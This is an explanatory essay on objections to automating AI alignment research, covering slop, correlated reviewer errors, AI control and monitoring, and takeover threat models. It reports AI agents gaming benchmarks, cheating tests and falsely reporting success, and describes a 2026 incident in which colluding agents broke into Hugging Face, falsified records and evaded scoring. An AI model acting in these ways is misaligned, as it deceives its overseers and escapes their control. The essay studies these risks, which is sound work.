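# Objections to Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's case for automating alignment research, and the replies

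## What does Cirstea propose, and why?

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea is an independent AI safety researcher who argues that AI systems should do most of the research needed to make far more powerful AI systems safe. After a PhD and a postdoc in machine learning, Cirstea developed most of this argument with funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. Cirstea is also interested in the intersection of deep learning, neuroscience and alignment, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*.

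Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever the effect on their safety. People in both fields expect that capabilities research may one day produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Developers now teach language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its rivals) to behave well largely by having people rate their answers, but people cannot reliably rate the work of something much cleverer than themselves. Cirstea proposes to address this problem with automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing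 up the results.

### The plan and its model

Cirstea makes the case most fully in *How promising is automating alignment research?* (Cirstea, 2023), a proposal for a literature review at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work together on research projects. Cirstea posted it on 28 November 2023 to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk.

Under the plan, developers first build a human-level automated researcher, an AI system about as good at research as a skilled human, and align it well enough to trust it with the job. They can then run very many copies of it, because a trained model is a large file of numbers and the computers that trained it can run many copies at once. The copies work on how to align a superintelligence, the problem that people could not solve in time. Human researchers would have to align only a system about as clever as they are, because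 an aligned automated researcher, Cirstea writes, in principle "allows for fully delegating the problem of aligning superintelligence".

The blueprint was OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years. According to the summary of AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would work out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI planned for each generation of trusted AI to help make the next, stronger one trustworthy, a process often called bootstrapping. To align the first automated researcher, the team would train it with other AI systems helping to judge its output, search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network,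 and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received close to that share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had ever defined how to count the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Because it never had the resources for its more ambitious ideas, its end is poor evidence on whether the plan could work, though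 it is better evidence on whether a company will commit resources to such a plan while it has products to ship.

Support for the idea continued after the team disbanded. In *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research*, Thibodeau reports that Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, still considered automated alignment the best bet for the medium term. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic cited the 2023 plan as a starting point for a study in which AI agents tried to train common faults, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. The researchers chose this task partly because public benchmarks can measure success at it, which they can't do for much alignment research.

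### Cirstea's reasons

Cirstea's first reason for automating alignment research is scale. If the plan works, he expects it to produce "the equivalent of millions of person-years of alignment research" within a couple of months, more than unaided humans have ever done. He thinks no other research agenda in the field could grow as fast.

Cirstea also expects systems similar to today's to be relatively easy to align, at least "non-robustly", or well enough for the job though not against every conceivable pressure. Cirstea gives part of the reasoning in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspecting that notions such as helpfulness and honesty are abstract enough for a model to learn from language alone, and that comparisons between language models and human brains suggest this is already happening. In a footnote to the proposal, Cirstea adds that the sooner automated research arrives,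 the more the systems doing it will resemble present ones, and the better present evidence will apply to them.

Commercial incentives support the same conclusion. A company that wants to sell an assistant has to make it do what customers ask, so many firms will pay for at least some alignment of current systems even if they don't care about superintelligence. Nobody has the same motive to align a system that does not exist yet and whose design is unknown. This argument is good where customers can judge what they are buying, but weaker for research whose quality they cannot judge, and an automated alignment researcher would produce a good deal of such research.

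Running copies of a model also looked very cheap to Cirstea compared with the slow work of bringing new human scientists into the field, based on what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 at the time. A funder could therefore put large sums to use quickly. In the same forum comments, Cirstea called the AI spending plans of Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety, far too conservative. Cirstea estimated that it had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in a year, and named automated safety research among the things that could absorb much more. But a funder would also have to pay for the computing power that experiments need, and OpenAI's team ran short of it at one of the richest AI companies in the world.

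The last reason was that automating alignment research was neglected. In 2023 Cirstea knew of only one well-resourced public plan to do it, OpenAI's, and of hardly any attempts to review the evidence on whether such plans are feasible and safe. This argument is now the most outdated. Thibodeau now describes automation as a core part of the strategy for scaling AI safely to superintelligence.

### A million person-years in two months

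The claim about scale is easy to check. If W is the amount of research in person-years, t the time available in years and s the speed of each copy relative to a human, then the number of copies needed is

N = W / (s × t).

Doing one million person-years of work in two months would take six million copies running at human speed, or 600,000 at ten times human speed. "Millions" of person-years would take proportionally more.

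Cirstea has credited the argument that one company could run so many copies to earlier writers, among them the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) forecast the language models of 2030 from trends in computing power, data and speed. Training a model takes so much computation that the same amount, used to run the model, would produce an enormous amount of work. Steinhardt estimated that in 2030 it would produce 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If each copy worked five times as fast as a person, 1.8 million copies would finish that work in 2.4 months.

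The last step also requires the company to own enough hardware to spend the whole budget in so short a time. Allowing for this, Steinhardt estimates that if training takes up to 1.2 years, the same machines can run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed. In two months those copies would do 250,000 person-years of work, rather than millions. A shorter training run would imply more machines and so more copies, and Steinhardt thinks a determined company could add a further factor of ten by acquiring more hardware. Cirstea's figure is therefore possible on these assumptions, but towards the optimistic end.

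Steinhardt measures speed in words, against a human thinking rate of 380 words a minute, so a "person-year" here is a year's worth of text, not a year's worth of good research. A million person-years in two months also differs from a long career, because a copy running at ten times human speed gets only twenty months of consecutive thought in that time. This suits problems that split into many parallel pieces better than those where each insight depends on the one before. Developers can instead run fewer copies faster. In Steinhardt's scheme, a fifth as many copies could run at 125 times human speed, which would give each about twenty years of thought in two months.

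Steinhardt lists three more obstacles. The models will be better than us at some tasks and worse at others. Experiments take time and computing power however fast the experimenter thinks. The models will also need steering, and Steinhardt's very rough guess was that a 2030 system could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or correct it. If that means five days, a million person-years of work done in two months would need about 73 million resets or corrections, far more than any human staff could make. Steinhardt expected people still to be directing machine learning research and evaluating its results in 2030, whereas Cirstea's plan depends on fully automated researchers.

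Cirstea names two further conditions for the plan to work. Systems of about human level must be relatively easy to align, and at least a few months must pass between the first fully automated alignment researcher and a serious chance of catastrophe. The copies would do their work in those months. In a later comment, Cirstea suggested that a coordinated pause, or a sufficient lead by one developer over its rivals, could secure a couple of months. In the proposal, Cirstea cites progress in AI governance, including the international AI safety summit of November 2023, as a reason to hope for the time, but would have liked much more coordination and less racing. The literature review was to study open questions including how long this period will last and whether AI will automate capabilities research before alignment research.

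### The forecast

Cirstea illustrated the stakes with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. On 10 November 2023, its forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10%, but at 3% if OpenAI announced by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. Cirstea wrote that, taken at face value, this difference would make automating alignment research "easily one of the most impactful projects" for reducing existential risk.

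The numbers cannot support that conclusion. The condition is only that OpenAI announces a solution, which it could do in error or for effect. Metaculus' short label for the condition, *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?*, obscures this by leaving out the announcement. The condition also doesn't require that AI systems did the research. Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast shows which worlds are safer, but not why. OpenAI is more likely to announce a solution in worlds where alignment was never very hard, where progress was slow enough to allow careful work, or where the leading companies took safety seriously. Extinction is less likely in all of those worlds, whoever does the research. Similarly, patients who leave hospital early are less likely to die than those who stay, but sending everyone home early wouldn't save lives.

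The condition now also looks unlikely to be met. NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* on Metaculus the day OpenAI announced its team. In June 2026, with a year left, the 218 forecasters gave it a 1% chance.

### How dangerous Cirstea thinks AI is

Cirstea's estimates of the risk are lower than those of many people who work on it. Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, criticizes an essay that puts the risk at about 1%. In a comment on that critique, Cirstea would not go quite that low, but had moved from roughly 10% to under 5% and worried more about misuse and bad governance than about technical failure. In November 2024 Cirstea gave a figure of about 20%, explaining that it included lasting totalitarianism and suffering on a vast scale, while the earlier figure had mostly meant extinction.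 Cirstea had become slightly more hopeful about the technical side, since models had come closer to automating safety research without yet showing very dangerous abilities.

By Cirstea's own account, most of the danger comes from problems that a technical solution to alignment would do least to solve, such as a dictator controlling an aligned superintelligence. The proposal leaves room for AI systems to work on governance too, but nearly all its arguments concern alignment.

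Cirstea knew that the strategy had critics and linked to one example in the proposal, *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, which welcomes OpenAI's commitment of money and people but says it is unclear how the plan makes the hard parts of the problem any easier. Like that post, most of the criticism is aimed at the general strategy rather than Cirstea's version of it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth warns of slop, AI output that looks sound but is wrong or empty, and doubts that the people in charge could tell it from real progress. Other critics fear that the automated researchers would be dangerous themselves, or would speed up capabilities research before they had made anything safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, thinks the plan gets the order wrong, because it makes sense to ask an AI to do alignment research for us only if we can already trust it.

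## Can anyone tell good automated alignment research from bad?

Cirstea's plan could give a lab a million person-years of alignment research, and the lab would then have to decide which parts to believe. John Wentworth expects the lab to decide wrongly, and thinks this is the typical way advanced AI would lead to disaster.

### Wentworth's slop argument

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, sets out the argument in the course of a dispute about another branch of safety research. A laboratory builds an AI roughly as capable as a human researcher and asks it how to align a superintelligence. Wentworth then relies on four premises:

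1. The AI produces slop, as current models often do.
2. Slop looks fine at first glance.
3. Nobody can safely test a proposed solution beforehand, because that would mean building a superintelligence to try it on.
4. The laboratory's alignment team has only worked on much weaker systems, so it doesn't understand the problem well enough to find the flaw by thinking.

The lab therefore believes it has solved the problem when it hasn't. It builds the superintelligence, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late to correct.

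This failure can happen even if nobody lies and the AI has no hidden goals. A test showing that the AI wasn't scheming would not help much, because an honest researcher can also give a wrong answer.

In one variant, the AI is sycophantic and mostly finds clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. In another, a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal or prove it sound. Wentworth expects this to produce arguments with "subtle and lethal loopholes", because finding an argument that convinces a particular group of people is much easier than solving the problem. If a thousand wrong arguments would convince the team and only one right one exists, a search for a convincing argument will nearly always find a wrong one first.

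Bootstrapping doesn't remove the difficulty either. If there are several generations of AI between the first automated researcher and superintelligence, each must keep the next from doing harm and also get it to make real progress on alignment. People have to start this process correctly, with the same limited ability to judge the results.

The third premise is hard to dispute for superintelligence itself, though developers can test parts of a solution on weaker systems and hope that the results carry over. The first premise is easier to dispute, because better AI might stop producing slop.

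### Is slop only a sign of weak AI?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski found the first premise plausible after trying to use language models for mathematical research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Demski, 2025) describes the typical result as a proof that looks plausible but assumes what it was meant to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled Demski, and the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1 took longer to find. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so these examples no longer show what AI can do. Demski worried that models become convincing faster than they become truthful, though a mathematician can at least check a proof step by step.

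Steven Byrnes replied under Demski's post that an AI that produces slop is almost by definition an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail too, so it could not help anyone build a superintelligence. Byrnes instead sees the problem as that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, partly because trial and error works for the latter. He thinks people will probably manage the easier task first, with or without AI assistants. It then hardly matters whether the assistants failed at the harder one by producing slop or by admitting that they didn't know.

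Demski answered that a laboratory can quickly test whether an idea improves a model in the short term and discard the ideas that fail, so slop among them does little harm. The dangerous ideas appear to work and cause trouble months or years later. The AI can also train on the quick results, which would make it more reliable about short-term effects than long-term ones. It could therefore be strong enough to speed up its own development and still produce slop about the long-term consequences.

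This answers Byrnes's first point, but Demski conceded that the argument depends on laboratories caring about the answer. A company that would go ahead regardless gains little from an AI that says "I don't know". The distinction matters for Cirstea's plan because an honest admission of failure gives laboratories a reason to hold back for the few months the plan needs, and a convincing false solution takes that reason away.

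### Errors that reviewers share

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that even a capable AI with no wish to deceive could mislead a laboratory. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success, so people must judge the results by opinion. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but on others human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and abandoned the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley and Einstein's theory of special relativity. A laboratory that wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may deploy it before any later work can correct the mistake.

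Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can directly observe whether a powerful AI will misbehave once it has the chance. Researchers instead run honesty tests, look for warning signs inside the network or experiment on weaker models, and then must judge how far the results apply to powerful AI. Capabilities research usually has a target that is easier to measure.

Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI researchers to be harder to catch. If developers train an AI on human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones people don't notice. Some will also be errors no human would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later work might rest on concepts that people cannot follow. Current models already give some cause for concern. On coding tasks that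 were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People still catch many errors like these fairly easily.

Bowkis and colleagues go further than Wentworth, arguing that the overall verdict can be wrong even when every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, with a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is 20%. Copies of one model share their training and their weights (the numbers that make up the model), so they are likely to share assumptions too.

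The same effect limits what extra reviewers can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 proposal in 100 is sound, and that a reviewer passes 90% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, these would get through:

| Review | Sound proposals | Unsound proposals | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two independent reviewers | 81 | 99 | 45% |
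| Three independent reviewers | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Any number of reviewers who make the same errors | 90 | 990 | 8% |

A laboratory that knew it was in the last row would trust none of the proposals, so it would lose most of the benefit of automation but wouldn't be misled. The danger is that a laboratory will mistake three reviewers who make the same errors for independent ones. It would then believe each accepted proposal had an 88% chance of being sound, when the true chance is 8%.

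Running more copies doesn't help. Ten times as many proposals would include ten times as many sound ones and convincing failures alike, so the share of accepted proposals that are sound would stay at 8%. Training for approval would make it worse. If it raised the proportion of unsound proposals that pass from 10% to 50%, fewer than 2% of the accepted ones would be sound. Better researchers would help far more. If half of all proposals were sound before review, 90% of the proposals a single reviewer accepted would be sound. Byrnes is right to that extent, but a laboratory would have to know how good its AI researchers were, which is hard to find out on fuzzy tasks.

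### Cirstea's replies, and Carlsmith's division

In reply, Cirstea proposes starting with work that AI can already do safely and using it to reach work that is harder to judge. Cirstea names several routes in undated forum comments. One is weak-to-strong research, which studies how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to do well on tasks the supervisor cannot judge reliably. AI could also review research or take over parts of the work on brain emulation, which aims to reproduce the workings of a brain in a computer. Cirstea also wants researchers to formalise more of their theory so that computers can check it.

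The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops a similar strategy in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides research by how people judge its quality. In empirical research, they can run another experiment, and sometimes just check whether a number goes up. In formal research, they can check a proof. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall case that a system is safe, they can do little except think and argue. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging empirical and formal work, but a weak record of judging conceptual work.

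Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research first, and use huge amounts of it to improve the methods for judging the rest. AI researchers could test ways of splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, or of having two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge. They could also look inside the model doing the research to see whether it is trying to get things right. Cirstea thinks some of this is already cheap, citing an estimate that an automatic description of what one artificial neuron does, at roughly human quality, costs under five cents.

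Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level researcher needs no major conceptual advance. But someone still has to judge from the combined evidence whether it is safe, which is partly a conceptual task. Carlsmith also assumes that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will need more conceptual work.

For both Cirstea and Carlsmith, the difficult step is from work that can be checked to work that can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the training may teach the wrong thing, and confirming that the skill has carried over requires being able to judge the new tests. Splitting the judgement into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge, and someone must still combine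 the results without treating judgements that share an error as independent evidence. Automated reviewing has a related weakness, because an AI that learns to predict which papers human reviewers accept will also learn to accept the ones they wrongly accept.

These difficulties don't show that the step is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues propose to measure it on questions whose answers somebody already knows. They would give non-experts AI help with problems that only experts can judge, or give AI the records of finished research that it has never seen. If the methods failed in these tests, a laboratory would have a clear warning before relying on them.

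Formalisation avoids the problem of persuasion because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, and how convincing the proof sounds does not affect the result. Demski proposed to use this against slop by asking a model for a machine-checkable version of its proof and counting it as a failure if the model could not supply one. But the computer only confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. It remains a fuzzy question whether a formal definition of "the system does not deceive its users" captures what people mean by those words. Demski thinks the field still lacks a good formal account of what solving the hardest parts of the safety problem would mean, so there is not yet a theorem to prove for those parts.

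### What automated researchers have achieved

Two studies at Anthropic show how well AI now does at the checkable end. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak-to-strong problem, the first of Cirstea's routes. A small model had to train a larger one to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

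PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after the weak teacher has trained it, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

It is less clear how well the result transfers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but that the second-best method made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their simple set-up was to blame, and they tested only one idea. But Cirstea's reply relies on the hope, which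 Anthropic shares, that general weak-to-strong methods will help train AI to judge fuzzier work, and the methods have to transfer to do that.

The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents worked out the correct labels for test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of this, but they caught and disqualified these entries. Testing a method on unfamiliar data is a normal safeguard against such tricks, but on mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data passed that test too. Similarly, an unsound research proposal can pass a second reviewer who has the same blind spot as the first.

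In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of small language models. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed training methods, used about half an hour of one chip's time on each, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Reward hacking means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

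The researchers compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people, who had each worked in AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours to write a proposal. The human ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the AI methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also checked that the methods hadn't badly damaged the models' other abilities, but the check could miss a drop of about ten points, and the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases.

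Chen and colleagues judged success by benchmarks, and their most important caveat is that the results may therefore not extend to the fuzzy research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The study is good evidence for Carlsmith's view that AI can automate much of empirical alignment research. It barely affects Wentworth's argument, which concerns a problem for which nobody has a benchmark.

Cirstea also cites studies of AI-generated research ideas as a sign that models are acquiring "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic's results are mixed. In the April study, agents did much better when people gave each of them a different starting direction, however vague. In August, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own. How good ideas look before they are tested is also a doubtful measure of taste. When Wen and colleagues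 had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents made much less progress than when they could develop ideas as they went. Many quick experiments can make up for poor taste by weeding out the failures, but conceptual research allows few experiments.

Another experiment in the August study comes closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to remove all ten faults from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker AI can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least for faults that developers already know how to measure.

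The checks in that study still relied heavily on related models. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that looked for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the additional behavioural tests. The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

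## Would the AI researchers be dangerous, or speed up capabilities first?

Even if a laboratory could recognise good alignment research, it would still have to run the AI that produces it. An AI clever enough to work out how to control a superintelligence might also be clever enough to do great harm, and the company that owns it can use it for capabilities research instead.

### Can an AI be both safe and useful enough?

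Yudkowsky argues that it can't in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) to kill everyone. He expects that two years after one developer is able to destroy the world with its AI, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer therefore gains little by building only weak, harmless systems, because someone else will build a dangerous one. It needs its AI to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a misaligned AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, which he gives to show how much power is required, not as a proposal.

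Yudkowsky claims that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. If human abilities were enough, people could do it now. If they aren't, the AI must understand things its operators don't, so the operators can't check its plan by working out all the consequences. The developer must then run a system that could kill everyone and rely on it not to. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design prevents it. Developers also have to instil this restraint in weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable, and hope it carries over to stronger ones. Some problems may not appear early enough to study, because an AI has no real option of overpowering its makers until it is strong enough to succeed.

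Alignment research looks less demanding than destroying every GPU, because the AI can work in text and code, and people can discard a proposal they don't trust. Yudkowsky thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably manipulate them through anything they read, but Cirstea's plan starts with a system of about human level. However, careless competitors could ignore an alignment method unless someone persuaded or forced them to use it, so by Yudkowsky's standard it isn't a pivotal act.

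Yudkowsky argues that humanity won't have a hundred years and unlimited retries to solve alignment, not that solving it is impossible in principle. Automation could supply the years of thought but not the retries.

The danger also depends on the number of AIs. One human-level AI may be no more dangerous than one clever person, but the plan calls for hundreds of thousands of fast copies working inside a company's own computers.

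### Ten times the research for 1% more risk

Cirstea thinks much safety research doesn't need AI that powerful. In an undated comment, Cirstea is "pretty confident" that AI can make prosaic safety research, work on current kinds of AI, at least ten times faster without adding more than 1% a year to existential risk. Cirstea offers an intuition for this rather than a calculation. Coding and mathematics are among the most useful skills for safety research, and models had already won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could do programming tasks that take people about four hours, while posing little existential risk.

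If 1% means one percentage point, a year of this would be worthwhile as long as ten years' worth of safety research lowered the total risk by more than one point. The research would have to remove a twentieth of the danger if the risk starts at Cirstea's 2024 estimate of about 20%, or a fifth if it starts at 5%, and neither reduction is absurd. But Cirstea also suspects that developers barely use some safety measures they already have, such as removing the most dangerous material from training data. If so, discovering more measures faster will reduce the risk by less than the tenfold figure suggests.

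The claim also covers much less than the original plan. Suppose 1,000 people do prosaic safety research. Making them ten times as productive gives 10,000 person-years of work a year, so a million person-years would take a century. The plan needs that much work in months, from systems that can work without people. The low risk from an assistant is weak evidence about the risk from a successor that runs the whole research programme.

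Today's assistants are also considerably more capable than those behind Cirstea's evidence. Cirstea's four hours is a "time horizon", meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of figures from the AI testing organisation METR, puts the growth in time horizons at about ten times a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

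In 2024, Cirstea also suggested limiting the risk by having smaller, safer models do much of the safety research, because most such research had used models well behind the best. Anthropic's August study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 did useful work on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, gives this some support. But a model that is good enough to experiment on may not be good enough to design the experiment, and laboratories will be most tempted to use their strongest models on the hardest conceptual problems.

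### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

The danger from a human-level researcher also depends on how developers train it. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what people would write or do. In reinforcement learning, it tries things, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a worrying path in which developers use reinforcement learning for an extremely long time, until AIs learn to pursue particular outcomes in all kinds of circumstances.

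Cirstea replied that this would matter much less if safer methods had already produced roughly human-level automated safety researchers. Cirstea expected imitation to remain the most efficient way to gain new abilities until AIs were very close to that level, leaving only a small gap for reinforcement learning to fill.

Greenblatt agreed that the dangerous methods would barely matter if they arrived well after AI had made human researchers obsolete. But he pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, which needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning and still fell somewhat short of the best human players, though he didn't consider this strong evidence. Cirstea answered that AlphaStar was a specialised system with an easy measure of success and far fewer human examples to copy, and that even it had started with imitation. He put the chance at over 90%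 that imitation, a little reinforcement learning and reasoning in readable text could be enough to make human researchers obsolete, if laboratories were cautious and raced less.

The two were writing when Claude 3 was among the best models. Since then, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent speed of progress to reinforcement learning's growing share of computing power, and predicts that progress will slow once that share is large. This doesn't refute Cirstea's claim, which was about what cautious laboratories could do. But the agents now doing research come from the kind of training that Cirstea hoped developers could postpone. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction. Their conclusion gives little reassurance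 about models that have since been trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

Greenblatt thought much of the danger came instead from long reasoning that people can't read. Cirstea expected readable reasoning to stay competitive, and so far agents still write down many of their plans. But they need to write less than they used to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's model on 37 benchmarks without letting it reason in writing. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four.

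Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, warns that automated researchers seeking efficiency might themselves adopt training methods that make reasoning less readable. Even if the reasoning stayed readable, people couldn't read it all. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time staff could read. No manager reads everything that employees think, but a laboratory would have to trust other AI systems to choose what people should see.

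### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers, including Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, study the agents' behaviour. They report their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Cotra gives a personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those worked together on the attack. Most did so to learn how the test scored them, so that they could cheat without being caught. Some agents sacrificed their own results to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done. That month OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised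 its own research systems, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

An automated alignment laboratory would also consist of many capable agents working for days towards a measure of success. The incident shows that such agents can work together towards a goal nobody gave them, and that testing one copy may not reveal what a thousand will do together. It therefore weakens the inference that if AI assistants are harmless, research teams made up of them will be too.

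The incident doesn't provide a figure for existential risk. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Cotra writes that they weren't pursuing a long-term plan or trying very hard to hide from people. Cirstea's claim was also about earlier models. Still, compared with the cheating known six months before, Cotra feels that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. For that to become a takeover, the operation would have to draw in later models and defeat the company's monitoring while people handed over more and more work. She finds this plausible, but people could still interrupt it at any of these steps.

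OpenAI's next model did much better on a test the company based on the incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Lermen cites an examination of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while measurements inside its network found signs of such awareness in 29%.

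The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for outsiders to investigate, among other things, whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. Until somebody does, it is hard to know whether OpenAI has removed the cause or only this symptom.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

Even perfectly obedient AI researchers could make the world more dangerous if they sped up capabilities research first and alignment research had to catch up. Jan Wehner, who has tried to forecast the order in which AI will speed up different kinds of AI research, expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times faster before safety research does.

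Wehner rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgement with ratings from three AI models. A higher number means that automation should help more. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Averaging the ratings by factor shows where the gap of 1.24 points comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
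| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
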